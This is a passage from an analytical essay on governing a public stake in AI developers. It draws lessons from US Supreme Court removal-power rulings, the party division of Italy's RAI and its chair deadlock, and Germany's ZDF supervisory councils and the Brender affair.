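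Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in 2026, started from Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to one president. The president needs officers to help him do the work, and he can answer to voters for their conduct only if he can dismiss them. Most of the early American states had tried something close to a multi-key design, with governors who could act only with a council's consent. The framers of the Constitution considered and rejected this. In 1789 the First Congress deleted a clause that made the secretary of foreign affairs "removable by the President", because it would have implied that Congress could decide whether to give the president that power. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court upheld President Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster without the Senate consent that a statute required.

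The remaining exception was *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Later cases had classified making binding rules, deciding disputes and suing offenders as executive work, and the FTC does all three under about 80 statutes. Roberts concluded that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties", and he overruled whatever was left of the 1935 decision.

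Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution has no general rule on removal. She said the House in 1789 debated whether the president could dismiss officers at all, not whether Congress could limit the grounds. She also pointed to the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790. Its members included the chief justice, whom no president could dismiss from the bench. Roberts answered that a president could still have removed the chief justice from the commission. Historians are also divided. Sotomayor quoted Andrea Katz and Noah Rosenblum, who wrote in 2023 that most contemporary scholars consider the account of 1789 in *Myers* inaccurate. Roberts relied on work by Aditya Bamzai and Saikrishna Prakash that supports that account.

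She also objected, more practically, that Congress had given these agencies their powers on the understanding that presidents would not control them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, shared some of this worry. He noted that Congress would probably need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to take the powers back, since a president would veto the attempt.

### A party cap without protected members

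The law still bars more than three of the FTC's five members from belonging to one party, and the Court did not question that cap. But the cap doesn't require anyone to fill the other seats, so two Republicans ran the agency after the dismissals without violating it. As Sotomayor observed, a president can evade such a cap by firing every member of the opposing party.

Congress can still limit what a board can do after the president removes some of its members. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists quorums, supermajority votes and Senate confirmation among the tools that remain available. Suppose an AI board has seven seats, a cap of four per party and a rule that five members must approve any release. If the president dismisses the three opposition members, the remaining four cannot approve a release. He then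 needs the Senate to confirm a fifth member from outside his party, though that member could be an independent sympathetic to him.

The president cannot get an approval alone, but he can disable the board at any time by dismissing members. Vacancies disabled the Federal Election Commission in the same way, but more slowly. Who benefits depends on what happens when the board cannot act. If releasing a model takes five votes, dismissals keep it inside the company, but if stopping a release takes five votes, they leave the managers free to release it.

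The power to dismiss members also makes capture more likely. In the earlier example, captured members of a seven-seat board had a 2.9% chance of reaching five votes. If the president can replace any member and the Senate majority will confirm his choices, an outside interest needs to capture only the president and that majority. If each has a 30% chance of being captured, the chance of capturing both is 9% if they are independent and 30% if one party leader controls both.

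The threat of removal may also make members who keep their seats more cautious. The Court in *Humphrey's Executor* thought it obvious that someone who serves at another's pleasure cannot be relied on to resist that person's will. A president may be able to influence a commissioner's vote without dismissing her, by letting her know that her job depends on it.

### Does voting shares count as executive power?

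A commission that only voted the government's shares would not make rules, decide disputes or prosecute anyone. Its defenders could argue that it was acting like any other shareholder, using its rights under state corporate law. The Supreme Court left some room for this argument by declining to define executive power fully. It noted that Congress has chartered bodies with no governmental power, including the Boy Scouts and the Society of American Florists.

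In the late 1910s the Philippines, then a US territory, gave the votes of the government's shares in a coal company to a committee of the governor-general and the leaders of the two legislative chambers. The two legislators could outvote the governor-general. In *Springer v. Philippine Islands* (1928), the Supreme Court held that choosing the managers of a government business is an executive act, which legislators cannot perform. The case applied the territory's own governing law, but that law separated powers much as the Constitution does. If choosing a company's directors is executive work, the people who do it for the United States probably have to be removable by the president at will, and the Sanders bill's for-cause clause would probably fail.

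If the Court struck down the commissioners' protection from removal, the rest of the bill would probably survive. When the Court has struck down removal clauses in the past, it has usually left the agency and its powers in place. Congress would then have created a fund with half the votes in every large AI company, whose commissioners the president could dismiss at will. Congress could guard against this by including a fallback in the law, such as a rule that the shares lose their votes if a court strikes down the protection.

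The majority also did not say whether presidents may directly dismiss ordinary civil servants or inferior officers, who work under a superior such as an agency head. A Lawfare analyst read both of the day's decisions twice and was still not sure which reasoning the Court had adopted. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give the president direct control of nearly all federal employees. The directors a commission places on company boards might be among the officials whose status the majority left open. Even if a president could not dismiss them directly, he or she could influence them by dismissing the commissioners who appointed them.

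### The Federal Reserve's exception

In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before her appointment. Her term runs until 2038. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep her in office while her lawsuit continued. Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, held that the president had to explain the evidence to her and give her a chance to respond, and that "cause" must mean unfitness for the post, not a wish for a more agreeable replacement.

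The constitutional difference comes from the Federal Reserve's predecessors. The First Bank of the United States (1791) and the Second (1816) both belonged partly to the government, but private shareholders chose most or all of their directors. The president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage a public bank's credit. Roberts concluded that the founding generation had accepted independent control of monetary policy and that the Federal Reserve continued the practice.

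Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at money, which is a fair question for AI because customers and foreign governments might also distrust a model that a politician could secretly alter. But the exception depends on history as well as the danger of interference, and an AI board has no eighteenth-century predecessor. Congress also could not safely put AI shares under the Federal Reserve, because a footnote in the opinion warns that the Court was not approving new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

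Cook's protection is provisional. The Court did not decide whether the allegation was true or serious enough to justify removing her, and the president may try again after giving her a hearing. The Federal Reserve's independence is more secure than the 5–4 vote suggests, because only one of the four dissenters, Justice Clarence Thomas, argued that the protection was unconstitutional. The other three mostly objected to deciding so much at an early stage of the case, and the government had not contested the protection's constitutionality. Still, Jones Day (2026), a law firm, considers it unsettled how much executive power the Federal Reserve may exercise while its governors are protected. Congress could also repeal the protection by ordinary law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that any such change must come through legislation (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but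 not Fed director*).

### Is the president himself the democratic check?

Supporters of *Slaughter* think the danger is a keyholder protected from removal. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Caruso argues that for-cause removal produced officials who could set policy and prosecute people "with no meaningful check on their power". Roberts made the same argument, citing Hamilton, who thought sharing executive power among several people hides faults because each can blame the others. The majority also quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenters, who wrote that insulating agencies from the president tends to increase Congress's control over them.

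If seven trustees approve a model that causes a disaster, voters cannot dismiss any of them, which is a serious objection to any multi-key design. But voters can only punish what they find out about, and an AI developer can deploy a model internally in secret. A second-term president cannot run again, and a president who used a model to monitor opponents might damage the next election before voters could respond. The argument for presidential control is much stronger for deciding how to spend the dividends from AI shares than for deciding who may use the models.

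Critics of the ruling emphasize the risk of abuse. Dorf on Law's *One Grudging Cheer and Multiple Emphatic Jeers for Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) calls it support for "political cronyism as against professional government". *Washington Monthly* describes it as one of several decisions under Chief Justice Roberts that have reduced Congress's role. The *California Law Review* essay *A President Unbound* contrasts it with *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), in which the Court voted 7–1 to protect a prosecutor investigating senior officials. Even Gorsuch warned that a business out of favor with the White House could now face several agencies acting together.

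### Why Congress cannot keep a key for itself

If the president controls the commissioners, Congress might want its own veto, but three Supreme Court cases rule out the obvious ways to get one.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, to remain in the country. A statute let either chamber of Congress reverse such decisions, and the House reversed this one. The Court struck down the House's veto even though Congress had written nearly 300 similar vetoes into law over 50 years.

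In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not hold executive power. A deficit law had let the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office and whom Congress could remove, determine spending cuts that the president had to carry out. The law included a fallback procedure in case the Court struck down the main one, and the fallback took effect after the ruling.

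The closest precedent for an AI holding is *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991). In 1986 Congress agreed to transfer Washington's National and Dulles airports to a regional authority on condition that a review board of nine members of Congress could veto its major decisions. The members supposedly served as individuals representing airport users. The Supreme Court struck down the board 6–3, holding that agents of Congress could not exercise the veto if it was executive, and that it had to take the form of a bill if it was legislative. Congress then rebuilt the board with outsiders chosen from lists that congressional leaders supplied, and reduced the veto to a power to delay decisions. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that version too, in 1994.

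A committee veto over model releases would fail for the same reasons. But Congress can get much of the effect by changing the default outcome. It could forbid a federal AI project from training a model above a certain size until a new statute allowed it, or let the project's authority expire every two years. The Court said in *Chadha* that time limits and reporting requirements were acceptable. The project could then continue only with the consent of both chambers and, normally, the president. This would cause delays, and either chamber could end the project by doing nothing.

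Committees also have informal vetoes. Louis Fisher, a scholar of the separation of powers who worked for Congress, documented that after *Chadha* Congress enacted hundreds of provisions requiring committee approval. Agencies often comply with these provisions, despite their doubtful legality, because the same committees write the agencies' budgets. An AI project's managers might likewise clear a release with an appropriations chair by telephone. The release would then have a real second approver, but nobody outside would know who it was.

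### When a company becomes part of the government

A company that counts as part of the government must respect constitutional rights, and the president may have a claim to control its officers. Congress cannot avoid this by calling the company private. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak, the passenger railroad, for refusing his political billboard. Although the statute that created Amtrak said it was not a government agency, the Supreme Court held that it was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because Congress had created it by special law to pursue governmental goals and had given the government permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

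The second Amtrak case, *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), extended this to the separation of powers. Congress had let Amtrak help write performance standards that affected freight railroads, which complained that a private company was regulating them. The Court held that Amtrak was governmental, citing its public goals, its government-held stock, close supervision by Congress and the executive branch, and a board on which presidential appointees formed a majority. The case returned to the appeals court, which ruled in 2016 that a company with its own commercial interests still could not have regulatory power over its competitors. That court later accepted the standards once a neutral agency, the Federal Railroad Administration, had to agree to them.

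A national AGI corporation set up by Congress would almost certainly meet the *Lebron* test. A 5% stake would not bring OpenAI within the test, since Congress did not create the company and would not choose most of its board. The Sanders plan falls in between because the fund might elect every director of a company that private founders started, and courts could reasonably decide either way. If they treated the company as governmental, a user it had banned for political opinions could sue under the First Amendment.

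### Four possible keyholders

| Keyholder for a federal AI holding | Settled | Doubtful | Barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan commission | Congress may require a quorum, a supermajority and Senate confirmation | For-cause removal for members who only vote shares | For-cause removal for members who regulate, as at the FTC |
| Congressional committee | It may hold hearings and demand reports | Informal promises to seek its approval, which no court would enforce | A formal veto, or the power to vote the shares |
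| Board modeled on the Federal Reserve | Congress may copy its long, staggered terms and separate budget | The same protection from dismissal, without a similar history | The same protection, if the board regulates AI companies as the FTC regulates businesses |
| Private trustees | A company's own charter may give them powers | A statutory trust that votes the government's shares | Final regulatory power over other companies |

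A commission could still be worth having if the law fixes the number of votes needed to act and makes inaction the safe outcome. Its members could block one another and management, but not reliably the president. Binding lists like those in the Sanders bill add a further risk, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether congressional leaders may limit a president's choice of officers in this way. A list with one name would come close to letting those leaders make the appointment.

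Private trustees have the best chance of keeping a veto that a president opposes, as long as their power does not come from the government. When the government buys shares in a company, it takes them subject to the existing charter, including any rule that certain decisions need the trustees' consent. The trustees are not federal officers, so the president cannot dismiss them. He could still press the company to amend its charter, or have the government vote for the amendment if it holds enough shares.

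Trustees who vote the government's own shares are in a weaker position. In 2009, after rescuing the insurer AIG, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put a stake of nearly 80%, held for the Treasury's benefit, into a trust run by three independent trustees. The trust lasted about two years, and apparently no court decided whether the trustees were exercising executive power. After *Slaughter*, a president who wanted control of those votes would have a good argument that the trustees were exercising executive power. The government could avoid the dispute by giving up its votes and keeping only the dividends, but the public would then have no veto.

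## RAI: how Italian parties divided a public broadcaster

Parties that can block one another may divide the institution so that each runs its own part without asking the rest. Italians call this *lottizzazione*, after the splitting of land into building lots, and the best-known case is RAI, the state broadcaster. By the late 1980s, each of its three television channels informally belonged to a party. RAI is a clear case of shared capture because the parties together controlled nearly every senior post, though no single party controlled the broadcaster. More recently, it has also become a case of gridlock, with no confirmed chair since 2024 because the governing coalition and the opposition cannot agree on one.

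### A channel for each party

The government controlled RAI until 1975, and the Christian Democrats had led every government for nearly thirty years. In 1974 Italy's Constitutional Court ruled that the state could keep its national broadcasting monopoly only if the executive did not dominate the broadcaster's governing bodies. Parliament responded with Law 103 of 1975, which moved oversight to a commission of 40 members of parliament. The commission chose ten of RAI's sixteen directors, and the company's shareholders chose the other six.

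The parties divided the channels among themselves, though the law did not assign them. The parties on the commission had to agree on directors, and the directors had to agree on executives, and it was easier to trade posts than to find candidates everyone liked. The Christian Democrats kept the first channel and its news program, and the Socialists got the second. The shares reflected bargaining power much more than public support. The Communists won 34% of the vote in 1976, against less than 10% for the Socialists, but did not get the third channel, which had been on air since 1979, until 1987. The Socialists had more leverage because the Christian Democrats usually needed their votes to form a government.

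The parties also divided up jobs far below the board, including those of news editors, their deputies and ordinary reporters. In an old joke, a RAI manager hires one person for ability alongside two Christian Democrats, a Socialist and a Communist.

Lottizzazione, the division of RAI among the parties, lasted partly because each party had its own share to protect. A party that interfered with another's channel, or exposed favoritism there, could expect the same treatment in return. When each party can retaliate in this way, rivalry no longer makes them watch each other as it is supposed to.

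### The laws of 1993, 2004 and 2015

After corruption scandals destroyed the old governing parties in the early 1990s, parliament changed how RAI's board was chosen. Under a 1993 law, the presiding officers of the two chambers would choose its five members. One of these officers then came from the opposition, as had been customary since the 1970s, so the law seemed to require two independent people to agree. The custom ended in 1994, when Berlusconi's coalition won the election and took both posts. Later majorities did the same, which let one coalition choose the whole board without changing the 1993 law.

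Law 112 of 2004, known as the Gasparri law after the communications minister, Maurizio Gasparri, gave RAI a board of nine. The parliamentary commission elected seven members, and the economy ministry, which owns almost all of RAI's shares, named the other two. The law also introduced the rule that a new chair can take office only if two thirds of the commission approves, which led to the present deadlock.

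Law 220 of 2015, passed under Prime Minister Matteo Renzi, cut the board to seven and strengthened the chief executive, whom the board appoints on the ministry's proposal. Each chamber elects two directors. Every member votes for one name and the top two win, so a bloc with more than a third of the votes can be sure of a seat. The board that took office in autumn 2024 looks like this:

| Chosen by | Director | Political backing |
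|---|---|---|
| Government | Giampaolo Rossi, chief executive | Brothers of Italy (governing) |
| Government | Simona Agnes | Forza Italia (governing) |
| Chamber of Deputies | Federica Frangi | Brothers of Italy (governing) |
| Chamber of Deputies | Roberto Natale | Greens and Left Alliance (opposition) |
| Senate | Antonio Marano, acting chair | League (governing) |
| Senate | Alessandro di Majo | Five Star Movement (opposition) |
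| RAI's employees | Davide Di Pietro | None |

The governing coalition has four of the seven board seats, enough to win any ordinary vote. The Democratic Party, the largest in opposition, took no part in the election and has no director. The chair, however, also needs confirmation by two thirds of the commission, which had 42 members before they all resigned. According to Il Post's *Si è dimessa tutta la Commissione vigilanza Rai* (2026), 25 came from the governing coalition and 16 from opposition parties, and one sat with neither bloc. Confirmation took 28 votes, so the coalition needed three more, and any 15 members could prevent it. Il Post explains that the threshold is meant to make the majority find a candidate whom at least part of the opposition can accept.

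That part can be quite small. In 2018 the commission rejected Marcello Foa, the candidate of the League and Five Star Movement government, when Forza Italia withheld its votes. Forza Italia was in opposition nationally but was the League's ally in regional elections. Within two months the two parties had made a deal and the commission confirmed Foa.

### What happened to the news after 2001

In May 2001 Silvio Berlusconi's center-right coalition defeated the center-left. Berlusconi already owned Mediaset, the main private television group. Durante and Knight (2012), in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, used the change of government to test whether RAI's news shifted with it and whether viewers reacted. They measured how long politicians from each side spoke on the main news programs, and used surveys that recorded each respondent's political leaning and favorite news program.

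RAI's news moved to the right after the election, although its channels remained to the left of Berlusconi's private ones. RAI 3, the old Communist channel, stayed under the left's control throughout. In response, left-wing viewers switched from RAI's main channel to RAI 3, and right-leaning viewers became more likely to choose a public channel.

Both movements shifted what people watched to the left. Even the right-wing viewers who switched to the main RAI channel were leaving a private channel that was further right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a channel's slant runs from negative (left) to positive (right). The main RAI channel is at 0 and has six viewers, the private channel is at +20 and has four, and RAI 3 is at −10 and has none, so the average viewer sees a slant of +8. If the main channel moves to +10 and nobody switches, the average rises to +14. But suppose one left-wing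 viewer leaves the main channel for RAI 3, and one right-wing viewer leaves the private channel for the main one, which is now close enough to his taste. The average is then +11, so switching has offset half of the change. Durante and Knight found that actual switching offset a significant part of the shift but not all of it.

This is good evidence that control of the government brought influence over the news despite the parliamentary commission and a board that included people close to the opposition. It is weaker evidence about how the influence worked, because the study cannot separate orders from a minister, the choice of new editors, and the caution of journalists who wanted to keep their jobs. Ministers also make news, so the winning side's politicians would probably get more airtime even on a neutral channel. Speaking time doesn't measure tone or account for stories that editors drop.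 The study also covers only one change of government, in a country whose new prime minister owned RAI's main private competitor.

Appointments can also outlast the government that made them. Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso (2015) note that Berlusconi controlled six of Italy's seven national channels when he was prime minister. Out of office, he directly controlled only his own three, but he influenced the others through executives appointed while he was in power. They studied Italy's switch to digital television, which gave viewers many more channels and reached different parts of the country on different dates. The switch cut the vote for Berlusconi's coalition by at least five percentage points. Because the new channels competed with his private channels as well as RAI, party control of the public broadcaster alone cannot explain the result.

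### Pressure that leaves no vote

In April 2002, on a visit to Sofia, Berlusconi accused the journalists Enzo Biagi and Michele Santoro and the comedian Daniele Luttazzi of making "criminal" use of public television. He said RAI's new management had a duty to prevent it from happening again. None of the three had a RAI program the following season, and a court later ordered the company to reinstate Santoro. Berlusconi had no formal power to cancel a program, but his allies presided over both chambers of parliament and had just chosen RAI's board.

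That case is unusual because he spoke in public. In April 2024 RAI dropped a monologue about fascism by the novelist Antonio Scurati from a talk show shortly before the broadcast. An executive said the dispute was about Scurati's fee, but a leaked internal document cited "editorial reasons". Journalists at RAI went on strike the next month over what their union called suffocating political control. Nobody has shown that a politician asked for the cancellation, but RAI's editors owe their posts to parties and would not need a request to act in those parties' interests.

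Governments can also put pressure on RAI through its funding. For 2024, the government lowered the household license fee from €90 to €70 and made up the difference from the state budget. This made RAI more dependent on money that the governing majority could withdraw the following year.

### Two years without a chair

The economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, proposed Simona Agnes as chair in September 2024. The opposition refused to support her, objecting that the coalition had imposed her without the usual consultation of all the parliamentary groups. Il Giornale's *Vigilanza Rai, è stallo per il muro della sinistra* (2026) reports that the opposition also did not consider her impartial, because she sat on the board with Forza Italia's backing, while the coalition insisted that she was impartial.

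The opposition had enough votes to reject her, so from October the coalition's members stopped attending, which deprived the commission of a quorum. Linkiesta's *Che cosa è successo alla Commissione di Vigilanza Rai* (2026) describes this as a way to avoid a vote that the coalition expected to lose. The boycott also gave the coalition time to look for three more votes, but it did not find them.

A rejection would have blocked one coalition nominee, while the boycott stopped almost everything else the commission does, including its general supervision of RAI. In April 2026 President Sergio Mattarella called the situation "not acceptable". Roberto Giachetti, an opposition deputy, went on hunger strike over it, without success.

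On 2 July all 16 opposition members resigned, including the commission's chair, Barbara Floridia of the Five Star Movement. She accused the right of a "systematic boycott" and said the public broadcaster needed an active watchdog, with an election a year away. The coalition's members resigned later that day, accusing the left of seizing the commission and cynically exploiting the two-thirds rule.

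Mass resignation had worked once before. By custom the opposition chooses the commission's chair, but in 2008 the center-right majority rejected the opposition's nominee and elected Riccardo Villari, a senator from the opposition Democratic Party. His party expelled him, but he refused to step down as chair. Nearly all the other members then resigned, which led the presiding officers to dissolve the commission and form a new one. Because Villari belonged to the opposition, the majority had appeared to follow the custom while denying the opposition the choice that made it valuable.

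In 2026 the opposition would not cooperate with a replacement. Within a week of the resignations it declined to name new members and warned that anyone appointed without its consent would resign again, according to Zazoom's *Vigilanza Rai le opposizioni non indicano i nuovi componenti* (2026). The presiding officers, Ignazio La Russa of the Senate and Lorenzo Fontana of the Chamber, then set a series of deadlines:

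- In mid-September an initial deadline had already passed, and the parties got about another week, according to Zazoom's *Commissione Vigilanza Rai ultimatum di La Russa* (2026).
- The next was 16 November. The opposition sent no names. il Giornale reported that the presiding officers would then appoint members themselves, working down from the parties' leaders in parliament if the appointees were ready to resign at once or stay away.
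- On 20 November La Russa promised a commission by the following Tuesday, as Zazoom's *Vigilanza Rai La Russa promette la nomina della nuova commissione entro martedì* (2026) reported.
- On 28 November he was hoping for Tuesday 1 December, according to Romano (2026), in *Vigilanza Rai, La Russa punta a una nuova commissione martedì*. Some names were still missing, and he had yet to discuss the procedure with Fontana in person.

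A new commission might not end the deadlock. If the parties keep the same shares, the coalition will still be a few votes short, and the presiding officers who appoint members cannot make them attend.

RAI stayed on air throughout. Rossi ran the company as chief executive, a post that doesn't need the commission's approval. Marano, as the board's oldest member, had chaired it for about two years by November 2026. He had joined the board with the League's support, so the coalition still had a chair from its own ranks, though not the one it preferred. The default outcome therefore favored the coalition, which was boycotting the vote.

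Both sides are to blame, though not equally. Refusing Agnes was a legitimate use of the veto, whatever her merits, because the rule exists to let a minority say no. The majority's response, which left the commission unable to meet for nearly two years, was much less defensible. The opposition's conduct since July is harder to excuse. Stefania Craxi, who leads Forza Italia's senators, argued that the commission is above all a tool for the opposition and that those who desert it give up the oversight they claim to defend. Her own side deserted the commission first, which weakens her argument.

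### A simple majority and the European Media Freedom Act

The coalition wants to change the law. *Commissione di Vigilanza Rai azzerata dalle dimissioni*, a July story from RAI's own news service, Rainews, reported that the reform before parliament might reduce the two-thirds requirement to a simple majority. With 25 of 42 votes, the coalition could then confirm a chair alone, which would end the gridlock by removing the opposition's veto.

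The bill would also let the board choose the chief executive without the government. Gasparri, now a Forza Italia senator, says this strengthens parliament and weakens the government, according to Radiocor's *Ddl Rai*. That is true on paper, but in a parliamentary system the government normally has a majority in parliament, and on a board like the present one its parties could pick the chief executive by four votes to three. The bill would also lengthen directors' terms from three years to four, making them slightly more independent of whoever appointed them.

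A Senate committee finished voting on amendments to the RAI reform on 30 September. In early November, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni said the reform was well advanced and promised to pass it before the next election, according to il Giornale's *La riforma per “liberare” la Rai* (2026).

Both camps appeal to the European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation, most of which has applied since August 2025. Article 5 requires member states to ensure that public broadcasters are editorially and functionally independent. Governments must appoint the people who run the broadcasters through open and transparent procedures, using criteria set in advance, for terms long enough to protect their independence. They may dismiss those people early only in exceptional cases, with reasons that a court can review. Funding must be adequate and predictable, and a body or mechanism free from government influence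 must monitor compliance.

The act does not require a two-thirds vote or forbid parliaments to elect directors. It also does not cap the number of politicians on a board, unlike Germany's constitutional court, which set a cap for the broadcaster ZDF. The reform's sponsors can therefore reasonably claim that taking the chief executive's appointment away from the government brings Italy closer to compliance. Vincenzo Vita, a former center-left communications undersecretary, thinks the bill openly conflicts with Article 5. In *Fermate la legge sulla Rai, voglio scendere* (2026), he complained that the committee was voting down every opposition amendment, although six parliamentary groups had signed them, and he expected an EU infringement case.

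Vita has the better argument about the act's purpose, because a procedure can be open, with published criteria and a four-year term, and still let one coalition fill every important post. But much the same criticism applies to the existing law, under which the government proposes the chief executive, so keeping the two-thirds rule would not bring Italy into compliance either.

### A voice for each large party

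Lottizzazione has a serious defense. Italians had previously had a broadcaster run by one party, whereas a Communist voter in 1988 could at least watch a news program made by people who shared his views. The bias was also fairly open. Everyone knew which party controlled each channel, so viewers could discount what they heard or compare two programs. Durante and Knight's findings support this part of the case, since left-wing viewers could still turn to RAI 3 when the main channel moved to the right.

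However, the system protected only those who already had a share. Marco Pannella's small Radical Party campaigned for referendums that most large parties opposed, and in 1978 he and three colleagues sat gagged through one of their own RAI broadcasts to protest at how little coverage they got. Journalists with no party had poor prospects of promotion. Viewers could choose between three slants, but every newsroom owed something to politicians, so none had much reason to pursue subjects on which all the large parties shared an interest, such as public money for parties.

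On balance, sharing control of RAI among parties was better than control by one party and worse than the independence the Constitutional Court seemed to want in 1974. It limited the damage when a government changed hands, but it did so by giving parties a stake in the appointments that made the broadcaster easy to influence.

### Dividing up an AI developer

A state-controlled AI developer would be easy to split in the same way. Suppose three parties sit on its board, and its charter requires all three to consent to important decisions. The developer has one division for the consumer assistant, one for military and intelligence work, and one for safety testing. After a year of arguments, the parties reach an understanding that each will run one division and approve whatever the others propose for theirs.

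The charter has not changed, and the minutes would show a series of unanimous votes, but most of the charter's protection is gone. If each of the three parties has a 30% chance of being captured, independently of the others, the chance that all three are captured is 2.7%. Once each party decides alone for its own division, each division has a 30% chance of being controlled by a captured party, and the chance that at least one division is rises to 65.7%.

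The Italian defense applies best to the consumer assistant. A developer could offer three assistants with openly different political leanings and let people choose, as RAI's viewers did. The comparison is still imperfect, because a television audience hears the same broadcast and can argue about it, while an assistant can give each user a different answer in private. The defense fails for the other two divisions. Nobody can switch to another party's safety testers, and a rival party's control of the assistant does not help a citizen whom the intelligence division is monitoring.

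A charter could make such a bargain harder to keep. It could require the board to record each member's reasons for approving a dangerous release or a new government use, and let a minority of members order an inspection of any division. Below the board, it could bar parties from proposing candidates for jobs and have a panel with no party members make senior technical appointments. If the charter reserves seats for the opposition, the opposition's leaders should choose who fills them. Otherwise the majority can choose an opposition member who suits it, as happened with Villari.

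RAI's two-thirds rule also applied to the wrong post, because it covered the chair while a chief executive chosen by the government ran the company. An AI developer's charter should apply its highest threshold to the chief executive and specify what happens if no candidate reaches it. For example, a nomination could fail after 60 days without a vote, so that boycotting the vote has the same effect as rejecting the nominee. An acting chief executive from outside the parties could then keep existing services running, without authority to train or release a new model.

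## ZDF: Germany's limit on politicians in broadcasting councils

To limit party control of ZDF, one of Germany's two national public television broadcasters, government officials and other political representatives, whatever their party, may together hold at most a third of the seats on each supervisory council. The Federal Constitutional Court imposed this limit in 2014, after politicians had used their consent power to end the tenure of ZDF's editor-in-chief. Politicians can no longer block decisions alone, but the party-aligned groups that settled votes before meetings survived the reform. According to one council member, these groups were still deciding elections in 2017.

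### Two councils and a director general

Germany's 16 states own ZDF, which they founded by treaty in 1961. A director general runs it and is responsible for its programs. The Television Council sets program guidelines, approves the budget and elects the director general. A smaller Administrative Council supervises the director general's management of the business and must approve his choices for senior posts. The states rewrote the treaty after the court's judgment, effective 1 January 2016 (ZDF-Fernsehrat 2015).

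| Who sends members to the Television Council | Before 2016 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| State governments | 16 | 16 |
| Federal government | 3 | 2 |
| Local government associations | 3 | 2 |
| Political parties | 12 | 0 |
| Churches and the Central Council of Jews | 5 | 5 |
| Other named associations, such as unions, employers and charities | 22 | 19 |
| Areas of society, such as science, music, Muslims and the internet | 16 | 16 |
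| Total | 77 | 60 |

The Administrative Council used to have 14 members: five from the states, one from the federal government and eight elected by the Television Council. It now has four members from the states and eight elected members.

Electing the director general or any of those eight members takes three fifths of all the seats on the Television Council, as does consenting to the director general's dismissal. Before the reform, the Administrative Council also needed three fifths, or nine of 14 votes, to approve a senior appointment. Politicians could block such decisions on both councils if they voted together. They held 34 of the 77 seats on the Television Council, where 31 votes were enough to block, and six of the 14 on the Administrative Council, where six were enough.

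The state premiers also influenced who filled most of the other seats. They picked many of the associations' delegates from lists of three names, and were not bound by any list when choosing the 16 members for areas of society. Kirchberg (2012), in *Der Fall Brender und die Aufsicht über den öffentlich-rechtlichen Rundfunk*, counted only the five religious delegates as free of state influence.

### How a tie removed an editor

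Nikolaus Brender had been editor-in-chief for about ten years when his contract came up for renewal in 2009. The director general, Markus Schächter, wanted to keep him, but Roland Koch, the Christian Democratic premier of Hesse and deputy chair of the Administrative Council, did not. Koch complained that ZDF's main evening news had lost 26% of its viewers since 2002. According to Schäfer's *Die „Causa Brender“* (2010), media journalists disputed his figures, and many people suspected that the real objection to Brender was that he belonged to no party's camp. In an open letter, 35 professors of constitutional law called the effort to remove him an obvious attempt to push out an independent journalist.

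On 27 November 2009 the council split 7–7. Brender needed nine votes, as DW's *German TV row* (2009) reported, so he left when his contract expired the following March. The council had also rejected Schächter's compromise of a shorter contract running to 2012.

The tie would have defeated Brender under simple majority rule too, so with that count the three-fifths rule made no difference. But the rule meant that Koch needed six votes to block Brender instead of seven, and that Brender's seven supporters had to win over two opponents instead of one. Four of the six politicians on the council belonged to the Christian Democrats or their Bavarian sister party. If those four voted together, they needed only two of the eight elected members. Five of the eight were former officials when Kirchberg examined the council soon afterwards.

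The supermajority requirement helped politicians remove Brender, who had resisted them, even though such requirements are meant to protect institutions from capture. Because his contract would end by default, nobody had to accuse him of misconduct or find nine votes to dismiss him.

Koch denied that Brender's integrity was the issue. He argued that the citizens who pay the license fee own the broadcaster and that elected politicians have the best claim to represent them. The journalist Bettina Gaus asked whether the critics thought Rupert Murdoch would be a more democratic alternative. Koch's side also didn't install a loyalist. According to DW's *Top job* (2009), the council agreed unanimously on Peter Frey, whom other journalists respected. But Peter Voß, a former head of a regional broadcaster, pointed out that Frey might lose the job in five years if he proved as independent as Brender.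 An editor who fears losing his job may soften a story without being asked.

An AI developer's head of safety testing could be just as exposed. If the contract lapses unless five of seven board members renew it, three members can remove a tester whose results they dislike. The developer could avoid this by giving the tester a single long term, or by continuing the contract unless five members vote to end it. Kurt Beck, the Social Democratic premier who chaired the Administrative Council, wanted a similar change at ZDF, where the council would have had to give reasons and reach a larger majority to refuse an appointment. If refusal had required nine votes, Koch would have been two votes short. The drawback is that the director general could then appoint almost anyone.

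### The judgment of 25 March 2014

The other premiers did not accept Beck's reform. He had hesitated to go to court because, he said, the states would be suing themselves. But in 2011 his state, Rhineland-Palatinate, brought a case, and so did Hamburg. The Greens had wanted members of the federal parliament to bring one but could not gather the required quarter, so the challenge depended on state governments that had seats on the councils.

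The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* starts from the constitution's guarantee of broadcasting freedom, which requires public broadcasters to reflect the whole range of opinion in society. Politicians are part of that society, and the state has to organize and fund public broadcasting, so even a premier may sit on a council. But politicians have a motive to use a broadcaster to win or keep power, so they may not dominate it.

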